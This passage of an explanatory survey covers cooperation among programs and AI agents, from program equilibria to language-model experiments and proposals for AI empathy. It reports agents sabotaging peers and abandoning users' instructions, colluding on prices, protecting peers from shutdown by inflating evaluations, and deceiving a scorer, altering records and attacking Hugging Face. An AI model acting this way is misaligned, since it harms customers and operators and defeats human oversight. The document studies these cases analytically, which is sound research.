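| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Simulation, ε = 0.05** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 95% of the time |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that programs of different kinds can also cooperate. For example, one kind of proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. It easily finds such a proof against the simulating program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's move.

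Cooperation through simulation is harder in groups of three or more. A program that simulates both its partners with probability 0.95 starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every simulation stops at the same point. Without a shared sequence, two players may disagree about whether the third would defect, and may fail to punish it together.

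### Programs by people and by language models

In practice, programmers have often found it hard to use an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that the top finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored it, and that the organisers of a later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate opponents. Oesterheld recalls that many entrants in an early tournament checked only whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway, much as a cheat might learn to look honest.

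Language models may be better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84 percent after they also scrambled nearly every other name. Models did worse on strategies that used chance. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, but even 88 percent accuracy is far from proof of what a program will do.

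The researchers also had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The programs could read each other's code during play, and after each ten-round game each agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped. In general, all three types scored highest against cooperative agents. The deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones to some degree, but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

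The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied more on past moves, and they were often variants of tit for tat. This is evidence that language models can write reciprocal programs, but not that those programs cooperate in a single encounter because of the code they read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types of agent would spread if higher scores made them more common. Readable code did not guarantee cooperation in either game they studied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin-collecting game that Foerster and colleagues also used, agents that only maximised their score took over.

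### Limits of transparency

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge arrays of numbers rather than a few readable rules. Proving how such a network will behave may be impractical, which is one reason to study simulation. But simulating another system requires at least the ability to run it, and Oesterheld expects that players usually won't see each other's full code, partly because owners have secrets to protect. A competitor able to run the system could also practise against it, as the learning agents did when they trained against a frozen partner and learned to extort it. And a system that could tell when it was being simulated could cooperate then and still defect in the real game.

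Partial information about another program may still help cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that spread through a population. They warn that more cooperation isn't always desirable. If two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misconduct, "cooperation" may mean covering for each other.

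A player may also show one program and run another, such as displaying FairBot while running a program that always defects. Tennenholtz's shared computer prevents this because it runs the same text that the other program reads. Without such a computer, suppose an inspector detects the switch before the game with probability d, and the other player defects if it is detected. The cheating player expects 5(1 − d) + d points, which is less than the 3 from honest cooperation only if d is above one half. Transparency therefore depends on an inspector or a secure computer that both sides trust.

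People can't submit their minds for inspection, so FairBot could never prove that a person would cooperate, and it would defect against even honest people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody thinks that humans are fully transparent, but they seem to be at least "translucent", since others can often predict what they will do. Institutions are somewhat easier to read because laws and constitutions constrain their decisions. People can also delegate a decision to software, as in Oesterheld's example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to manage donations.

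If the person moves first, however, only the program has to be transparent. A program that verifiably copies the person's move gives them 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and nobody can exploit it because it sees the move before responding. Hume's first farmer could safely help with the harvest if such a machine were bound to return the favour. The farmer would have to read the code or trust someone who had checked it. If the machine had to help first, its readable code would give the farmer no reason to repay it, so the farmer would need some other motive, such as a contract, a reputation or a conscience.

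## Language-model agents in games and shared work

AI agents increasingly run on large language models, which are too complicated for a partner to verify the way FairBot would. These agents deal with one another much as people do, by watching each other's behaviour and talking. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it can apologise, console, bargain and threaten, even though nobody has given it a rule for guilt or concern.

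People disagree about whether the models feel anything. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, insists that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and criticises Anthropic for telling its Claude models in a training document that their moral status is uncertain. A recent study found a pain-like signal inside some models, but Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, says this does not show that AI can suffer. Experiments on cooperation can measure how models respond when a partner cheats, smiles or asks for help, but they can't settle this dispute.

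### Strategy, reputation and facial expressions

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had six models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. As with the usual payoffs, defecting rather than cooperating gains a player 2 points if the other player cooperates (greed) and 1 point if the other player defects (fear of exploitation).

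The opponents were scripts that played either a generous or an extortionate zero-determinant strategy. Before the first round, the model was told that its opponent had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one or none. After each round, it received an uncaptioned picture of a computer-generated face. "Cooperative" faces showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the opponent exploited the model. "Competitive" faces showed joy after the opponent exploited the model and regret after mutual cooperation, as if the opponent had missed a chance to cheat. Other opponents kept a neutral face throughout.

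Three of the six models were older and answered immediately. The other three were "reasoning" models, which can work through a problem in text before choosing a move. Newer models have since surpassed all six.

In the experiment with older models, the opponent's strategy had an effect size of 0.555, and its facial expressions had an effect size of 0.036. A value of 0.5 means that a factor explains as much of the variation in cooperation as the whole analysis leaves unexplained. Both figures come from an analysis that also included people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The table gives separate effect sizes for each kind of player.

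| | Strategy | Reputation | Facial expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| **Claude 3.5** | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| **Claude 4.6 (reasoning)** | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| **Gemini 3 (reasoning)** | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| **GPT-5.2 (reasoning)** | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

Effect sizes are a misleading way to compare people with the models, because runs of the same model differ less than people do. This leaves less variation unexplained and makes the models' effect sizes larger, so people seem to respond less to almost everything. Although the effect size for faces was small, players in the first experiment cooperated noticeably more with opponents that showed cooperative expressions (55 percent of moves) than with those that showed competitive ones (44 percent).

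The reasoning models relied even more on strategy, whose overall effect size rose to 0.844. They cooperated on 91 percent of moves with generous opponents and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Facial expressions had an overall effect size of only 0.003, which was not statistically significant, although Gemini 3 still responded to them slightly. Faces still affected what the models expected their opponents to do, and they influenced decisions more when the other clues conflicted. In one game, Claude 4.6 called an extortionate opponent's regretful face encouraging but defected anyway, explaining that the opponent might otherwise keep defecting. This was sensible because such expressions are so easy to fake.

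The older models' defections are hard to interpret as either greed or fear. De Melo and colleagues also gave the models a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the opponent does, so neither greed nor fear is a reason to defect. The older models still cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, and GPT-4o once justified defecting as "safer" when it was not. The reasoning models cooperated every time.

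The reasoning models differed most in the last round, when the opponent could no longer respond. They generally defected against extortionate opponents. With generous ones, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the opponent had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when the opponent's face was cooperative.

Claude 4.6 gave up 2 points by cooperating in round 20, the last round. In a person, this might suggest guilt or sympathy. Claude's behaviour looks more like a habit of returning whatever it has received than a fixed concern for the opponent's points, because concern strong enough to produce this choice would make an agent cooperate with defectors too. An opponent who knew about the habit could safely defect against Claude in the last round, but would expect GPT-5.2 to defect in that round if it knew it was playing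 that model.

These opponents followed fixed scripts, so the results don't show how models treat partners that adapt. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) cites an evaluation called CoopEval in which leading models defected unless they had a mechanism such as contracts.

### Warmth in negotiations

A negotiation may depend on charm, which players have little chance to use in the prisoner's dilemma. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The final paper, published in *PNAS*, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according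 to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

Another language model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals more often than cold ones. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But they earned fewer points from the deals they reached.

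Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 percent of its negotiations and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 70 percent and earns 60 points per deal. The warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42, even though the cold agent gets better terms in the deals it makes.

One entrant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Vaccaro compares the success of warm agents to that of "nice" programs in Axelrod's tournaments, but tit for tat punishes a defection in the next round, whereas these agents met only once and could punish ruthlessness only by refusing a deal. A negotiator that tried only to maximize its points would accept any deal better than none, however rude the other side was. If agents turned down such deals, their refusals had the same effect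 as anger in people.

Warmth in this competition was a negotiating style that an agent could adopt without concern for its partner. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value for itself. An agent with concern would give up some of its own points when its partner stood to gain enough. Warm agents did earn less per deal, but that may be because they bargained less hard, not because they were concerned for their partners.

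The competition's overall ranking also favoured warmth because it counted how satisfied the other side was. One agent tricked its opponents into revealing the offers they would accept. It was among the best at claiming value, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12 percent for the impression it left, which lowered its overall rank. The results on deals and points don't depend on those ratings, so they are better evidence for warmth.

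Warmth may also matter less when one side is much more powerful. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, tells Walsh that people with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats them badly. The threat to walk away then loses its force, as retaliation does against a strong player that no longer needs its partner.

Agents can also reach deals that don't serve the people they represent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to pay $500 for a phone but whose agent agreed to $900. In the same research, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 percent more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable.

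### Sabotage and truces

Agents that share work may have goals that cannot all be met. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had access to the same program. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model they tested.

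With every model, the agents soon treated the others as deliberate opponents and began to sabotage their work. They locked one another out and disguised their own activity. Only one language could win, so the conflict was real, but the agents mistook incompatible instructions for hostility. This resembles Hobbes's "diffidence", in which people who expect an attack strike first. Running on the same model did not lead the agents to cooperate, because unlike Tennenholtz's programs, they had no rule for cooperating with copies of themselves.

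Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent shut the others out. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when every agent agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 performed best, with 98 percent of its runs ending in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled.

Agents often reached a truce by recognising that the others had conflicting instructions. They left apologies in the shared files, removed their sabotage, explained the problem and asked a human to intervene. One agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly". Those words would suggest guilt in a person, but a model trained on human writing has learned from many examples of how people write after a quarrel. The repairs are better evidence of future cooperation than the words, because an agent that removes its sabotage gives up an advantage,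 and the others can check that it has done so. This makes the repairs similar to the apologies that kept fakers out in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model.

Anthropic suspects that to settle such conflicts, agents need both perspective-taking, which means considering what the others want and foreseeing how they will react, and the judgment to stop and defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous. It attributes the older models' escalation to their repeated failure to consider others' goals. However, the experiment did not vary perspective-taking separately from the models' other abilities, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. General capability was not enough, since agents based on the strongest models often locked the others out before making peace.

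Perspective-taking also helped agents pursue their own advantage. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The contest worked as a commitment the agents had negotiated themselves, and it ended the conflict. But it also let the agents decide whose instructions to drop, a decision people would have kept if the agents had asked for help.

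### Too much trust and too little

Agents with a common goal can still fail if they trust the wrong partners. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of agents based on Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

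The weaker listeners resembled the people with amygdala damage who failed to adapt to their partners in trust games. Mythos 5's results suggest that an agent can learn to discount a liar's reports without being designed to feel fear.

Groups of agents also made the opposite mistake, ignoring a partner who was right. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly. Making agents more suspicious in general would therefore reduce the first kind of mistake but make this one more common.

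People have institutions such as courts, peer review and reputations to help them decide whom to trust. Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have equivalents, and that an agent nobody remembers has no reputation to lose. Without a way to coordinate, even agents with harmless goals can create waste. In one run, agents sharing a job-processing system submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

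### Collusion on prices

Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

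A simplified version shows why profit alone can sustain such an agreement. Suppose that 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for one unit and buy from the cheapest seller, or divide evenly if prices are equal. If n sellers all charge 20, they share a profit of 1,000 a round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of it once. If the others then sell at the wholesale price from that point on, nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

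(1,000/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The chance of another round, δ, must therefore be at least 2/3 with three sellers and 7/8 with eight. For the sellers, this is an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which charging 20 is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Their cooperation costs customers 1,000 a round, because competition would lower the price to about 10.

Sellers can collude in this way without sympathy or fear if they see one another's prices and expect to meet again. Anthropic also attributes the collusion to similarity, because agents based on the same model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. But similarity can hurt the agents too. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

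### Regard for other models

In the pricing game, agents gained by helping one another. Cassel and colleagues, working in a research programme run by Anthropic, studied situations in which one model might help another for the other's sake. They define "welfare regard" as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm a being that may have welfare, regardless of its usefulness. This is concern in the sense used in the first section.

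They studied Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. The table describes the four main settings.

| Model's role | Situation | Responses that counted as regard | Who did most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager** | A reviewer insults an agent working under the model | Comforting the agent or reporting the reviewer | Claude comforted most often |
| **Co-worker** | The model's jobs fill a shared queue, so another agent can't work | Giving up places in the queue | Grok |
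| **Peer** | Another agent says that it is struggling with a proof | Offering comfort or help | Kimi comforted most, Gemini offered the most help |
| **Researcher** | A user asks for an experiment that might harm another model | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections | Claude |

Across all seven settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38 percent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 percent, but the models differed greatly in what they did. Claude was more inclined to offer comfort than practical help, while GPT was the opposite. Grok never comforted a struggling peer, yet it was the most willing to give up its place in the queue. A study that counted only comforting messages would have missed this. Giving up resources is stronger evidence of concern than writing kind words, because an agent loses almost nothing by writing them.

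Responsibility seems to matter too. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent that worked under them 43 percent of the time but supported a peer only 14 percent. None of the five models reported the abusive reviewer in more than 10 percent of its trials.

Cassel and colleagues then tested whether Claude would abandon its own task to help a peer. Claude kept working when the peer's message expressed no distress or only moderate distress, but was very likely to help when the distress was high or extreme. In another test, Claude could intervene when one agent was abusing another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always intervened when fewer than three would go unreviewed. In three of the six abusive conversations, it intervened less often as that number rose; in the other three, the number made no difference. Someone with genuine concern would probably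 respond in much the same way to a peer's distress and to what helping would leave undone.

Other results fit genuine concern less well. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own families, while Grok treated other copies of Grok worse than it treated other models. When Claude could share resources, it gave them to a GPT model labelled as Claude 51 percent of the time, but to a Claude model labelled as GPT only 15 percent of the time. The label made a significant difference, but the actual model did not. Claude rarely mentioned the label when explaining its choices. It usually said that sharing with a peer labelled as Claude was efficient, and that it kept resources from a peer with another label because it had to focus on its own task.

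A model with this bias could still feel concern for others, because human sympathy also favours those who are close, as Hume observed. The model might also have reason to expect copies of itself to behave as it does. But if Claude's stated reasons leave out the label that changed its decision, they are poor evidence of its motives.

When asked to design experiments on other models, Claude expressed more concern for larger ones (rank correlation 0.86 across 66 models). Claude remarked that lying to a very small model was not "a meaningful ethical issue". A larger model might be more likely to have welfare, so the pattern could be reasonable. It also shows that Claude weighs models differently, as an agent might weigh people differently if its concern depended on how important it judged them to be.

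Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only apparent regard. A model might comfort another because it has learned to avoid text that resembles distress, because people usually comfort someone in distress, or because its training to be helpful extends to other models. It might also treat the other agent as part of itself or assume that the two share a goal. Models mentioned a possible test in fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts, but the possibility may have affected their behavior even when they didn't mention it.

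The same problem arises with people, since a generous act may come from sympathy, duty or a wish to look good. But researchers who study people can usually assume that they are capable of sympathy. Whether language models have that capacity is disputed, and a model that felt nothing could have learned from human writing to behave kindly and to give feelings as its reason. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a model helps because it feels something, but they do show that models sometimes help even when this hinders their own tasks.

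Even genuine concern could be dangerous. Developers often use one model to monitor another, which fails if the monitor covers up for the other model. Cassel and colleagues warn that an agent that regards shutdown or correction as harmful to its peers may have a reason to protect them from human oversight. They also warn that concern may help misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, to cooperate. They did not find that concern causes such collusion, and no model in their experiments secretly sabotaged the research. But they cite another study, *Peer Preservation*, in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluations.

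### Giving up a task for the group

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI cooperated against the wishes of their operators. The agents were taking a hacking skills test and were supposed to work separately. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

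*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes the findings of an independent investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, in which Cotra took part. The agents already had a way to get the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them deceive the scorer.

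Some experiments could make an agent fail its own test while giving the others useful information. Several agents volunteered and ended their own runs early. Cotra calls this "peer altruism" and says agents often joined shared projects that brought no particular benefit to their own tasks. According to METR's account, which Cassel and colleagues quote, the agents joined the attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers".

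Many of the volunteers had little left to lose. Axios reports that the group recruited agents that were nearing the end of their runs, or that had seen forbidden answers and so counted as "poisoned". One agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing its test, and can give up this chance to raise the chances of 500 other agents by 1 percentage point each. It loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 5. The sacrifice is then worthwhile if the agent values another agent's success at more than 0.4 percent (0.02/5) of its own, so an agent that cares very little about others could still look highly devoted to them.

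Cassel and colleagues mention other explanations. The agents may have identified with the whole group, so that helping it was a form of self-interest. They may have followed a policy that would benefit each of them if all followed it, or training alongside other agents may have rewarded such behaviour. Social pressure may also have contributed, since Cotra found that agents often pressed one another to accept sacrifices. Axios reported that one agent told another it should accept "permadeath". The agents' written records cannot show which explanation is right, or whether any of the agents felt something for the others.

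The agents cooperated well, whatever their motive. Students in Fehr and Gächter's public goods games contributed less and less when they couldn't punish free riders, whereas Cotra reports that these agents did not free ride. Some of the agents tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer, but people rely on the same kind of records to find out what agents have done.

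## Proposals to give AI empathy or social drives

The agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own runs to help one another, but they also broke into a company's systems. An AI system can evidently help its peers without showing much regard for people. Several researchers argue that AI systems living alongside humans need something like empathy, or the social drives behind it. They disagree about what to build, and few have built anything yet.

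### The comparison with psychopaths

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023, *Science Robotics*) argue that most work on artificial empathy tries to make machines recognise or display feelings, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. A system that can predict which remark will hurt someone can use the prediction to avoid the remark or to make it. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an account of related research at the University of Southern California, adds that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, while AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it. Cosmos' *emotional ai psychopaths and digisexuality* reports that Raffaele Ciriello similarly compares the empathy of companion chatbots to the kind psychopaths are capable of.

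The legal scholar Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines how closely AI agents resemble psychopaths. Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both can pursue goals effectively. AI agents most resemble "successful" psychopaths, who have little empathy but plan well and control their impulses. However, they lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopath is a conscious person who could in principle feel guilt, whereas there is not enough evidence that AI feels anything.

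Psychopaths also differ from AI agents in motive, because they usually want things for themselves, while an AI agent may do harm in pursuit of a goal somebody gave it. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel calls the models that broke out of their tests in 2026 "amoral" rather than evil, because they were only trying to complete their goals. The comparison with psychopaths therefore points to something AI systems may lack, but it can't be used to predict what they will do without it.

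Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, has tested how easily chatbots take on psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic personas. Crable reports that the chatbots did so after a little prompting and often became darker than prompted. Strongly prosocial prompts made them roughly neutral instead of very empathetic. These tests show which characters a model can play, but it may behave differently when nobody has asked it to play one.

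### Giving an agent needs of its own

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose making AI vulnerable as well as empathic. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. An agent would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio, who has since received a US patent for the idea, says that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

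In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) explain how concern for others might develop from such needs. Their agent can wear out and can permanently lose the ability to act. To avoid this, it tries to keep many future options open. Other agents can increase those options by helping it or reduce them by competing with it, so protecting other agents can become part of protecting itself. It may also come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself, because it can predict them much as it predicts its own body.

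Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of this idea with simulated agents that had to keep themselves fed. They based the design on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner who had none. Each agent was either full or hungry, and a full agent became hungry with probability 0.1 at each step unless it received food.

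The possessor, the agent holding the food, learned to reduce a "drive" score, which was about 3 when it was hungry and 0.05 when it was full. With only this score to reduce, eating was always its best move. The experiment then added half the partner's score to the possessor's own. If the possessor is full and its partner is hungry, passing the food lowers the combined score by about 1.5, while the resulting 10 percent risk of hunger raises the expected score by only about 0.3. Looking one step ahead, the possessor should therefore share. If both are hungry, it should eat first, because its own hunger counts twice as much.

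In a larger version, the possessor had to carry the food across a small grid. It could not see the partner's hunger directly, but learned to infer it from an outward expression. The table shows how long both agents survived on average.

| What the possessor could do | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Infer the partner's need | 342 |
| Count the partner's need as partly its own | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,812 |

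Knowing about the partner's hunger did not motivate the possessor to relieve it, but it made the possessor's help more effective once the possessor cared. In the simpler game, possessors that cared but could not see the partner's state passed food too often, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry.

Yoshida and Man call the added score "affective empathy", but it works like the weights on a partner's points in earlier simulations. The researchers chose the weight themselves. Agents that were vulnerable but lacked this score did not develop concern, even when an accident could leave either of them unable to move until the other brought food. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the experiment to support their proposal, but it is evidence against the hope that vulnerability alone will lead to care.

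The experiment did not fully test that hope. A partner's collapse ended the run for both agents, which should have given a selfish possessor a reason to help. But agents were rewarded for reducing the drive score, so a possessor that was already full gained almost nothing by keeping the run going. An agent that valued its own future more might have learned to protect its partner.

Even then, the agent would protect others because it needed them. A powerful AI system might not need people and could then stop caring for them, just as retaliation fails against a player who no longer depends on its partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's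 priorities, though they have not yet shown that such agents do.

### Design lessons from psychopathy research

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, has looked to psychopathy for clues about what an AI agent should have, and two experiments suggest what that might be.

In 2018 Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure and some dots, and asked how many dots either they or the figure could see. Most people answer more slowly about their own view when the figure sees a different number, because they take in the figure's view without meaning to. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores slowed down less. They could still work out what the figure saw when asked, so they seemed to treat perspective-taking as optional. A designer might therefore require an agent to predict how each action will affect people, with no way to skip this step.

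In 2004 Blair and colleagues had people decide whether to press a key when a number appeared. Pressing for some numbers won points, and pressing for others lost them. Psychopaths learned from the wins about as well as other people, but they pressed more often for the losing numbers, and larger losses did not make them more careful. This suggests that developers should check whether an AI agent learns from penalties as reliably as from rewards.

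Neither safeguard would make an agent care about others. Yoshida and Man's agent could have predicted its partner's hunger at every step and still eaten all the food, and a manipulative agent would find the predictions it was required to make useful. The experiments may also show a difference in motivation rather than ability. Someone who cares little about other people's feelings has less reason to make a habit of noticing them, and someone who doesn't much mind losing points has less reason to avoid the losing numbers. In that case, the designer would need to change what the agent values as well as how it thinks.

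### Approval as a reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the brain as a reinforcement learner with innate rewards, such as those for eating when hungry and avoiding pain. He argues that some of these rewards are social and that much of human kindness depends on them.

One social drive is Sympathy Reward, which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Another is Approval Reward, which works similarly when the friend's feelings are about oneself. For example, someone talking to their friend Zoe feels good if she seems pleased with them and bad if she seems annoyed with them. They then come to react the same way when Zoe is absent and they imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take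 pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have the same effect. Suppose lying gains an agent 5 points, and a supervisor takes away 20 points whenever it detects a lie. The agent gains on average from lying if the chance of detection is below one quarter. If it is clever enough to reduce that chance to 1 percent, its expected penalty is only 0.2 points, so it learns to avoid detection rather than to be honest. In people, Approval Reward responds to the thought of lying. An equivalent penalty would take away the 20 points every time the agent planned a lie, however well it could hide the lie, as guilt does for the partners in Frank's restaurant.

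To work this way, a reward function would have to respond to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. Byrnes says that researchers do not yet know how to build one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he sketches three steps:

1. Developers find the concepts in the agent's network that correspond to human emotions, and label them so that the reward function can use them.
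2. They make sure that the agent uses these concepts when it pays attention to people. Software that recognises faces and voices could help.
3. They reward the agent when it thinks that people are happy or that they approve of it. It could learn from videos of people and from conversations in which people judge its work.

Byrnes would leave out of an AI the human tendencies to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. But even the kinder drives could go wrong in a powerful system. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone on heroin, because it would care about people's pleasure, not what they wanted from their lives. Approval Reward could restrain it by making it proud to respect their wishes, but an agent that mainly wanted admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes thinks some balance between the two drives could work, though he does not know what it is.

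He also considers whether people are honest only because they might be found out. If so, Approval Reward would stop working in an AI system that nobody could catch. Byrnes concludes that pride in honesty can survive a large imbalance of power, but that it doesn't always develop. An agent that learns from people's approval may more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest, since people can approve only of what they see. He therefore favours starting with a dislike of confusion, which might grow into pride in finding the truth and sharing it. He admits that the route looks convoluted, and nobody has tested it.

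### Whether a human-like character would last

Byrnes expects powerful AI without empathy or social drives to be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that in practice an AI system can achieve difficult things only by searching for the actions that best achieve a goal or by imitating skilled people. A system that searches will use any means its goal doesn't rule out. If its goal is to make people happy, for example, it may drug them.

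Language models are an obvious counterexample, because many are capable but not ruthless. Byrnes agrees that today's models are not ruthless, and attributes this to training in which they learn to imitate people. Most people have Approval Reward, so the models pick up behaviour that comes from it. If imitation is enough to prevent ruthlessness, developers may not need to build in social drives.

Byrnes doubts that it will last as models learn beyond what people have written. In a discussion below the essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences there, they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to select ideas by their results. As the models learned more from their own discoveries, human writing would influence them less and less, until they pursued results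 by any means.

If each round of learning replaced 1 percent of the influence of everything before it, about 37 percent of the original influence would remain after 100 rounds and almost none after 1,000. But the original character would disappear only if the new material did not also carry it. Scientists spend decades learning things their parents never knew, and most do not become ruthless. One reader similarly objects that a model might learn the social instincts that restrain people along with how they invent things.

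Developers could also repeat the training that gives a model its character, but Byrnes expects this to become less effective. A model trained to call itself honest behaves honestly partly because, in human writing, people who call themselves honest often are. That link may weaken as the model moves further from human writing. If developers instead used a fixed AI judge to assess the model's character, the model might learn to fool the judge.

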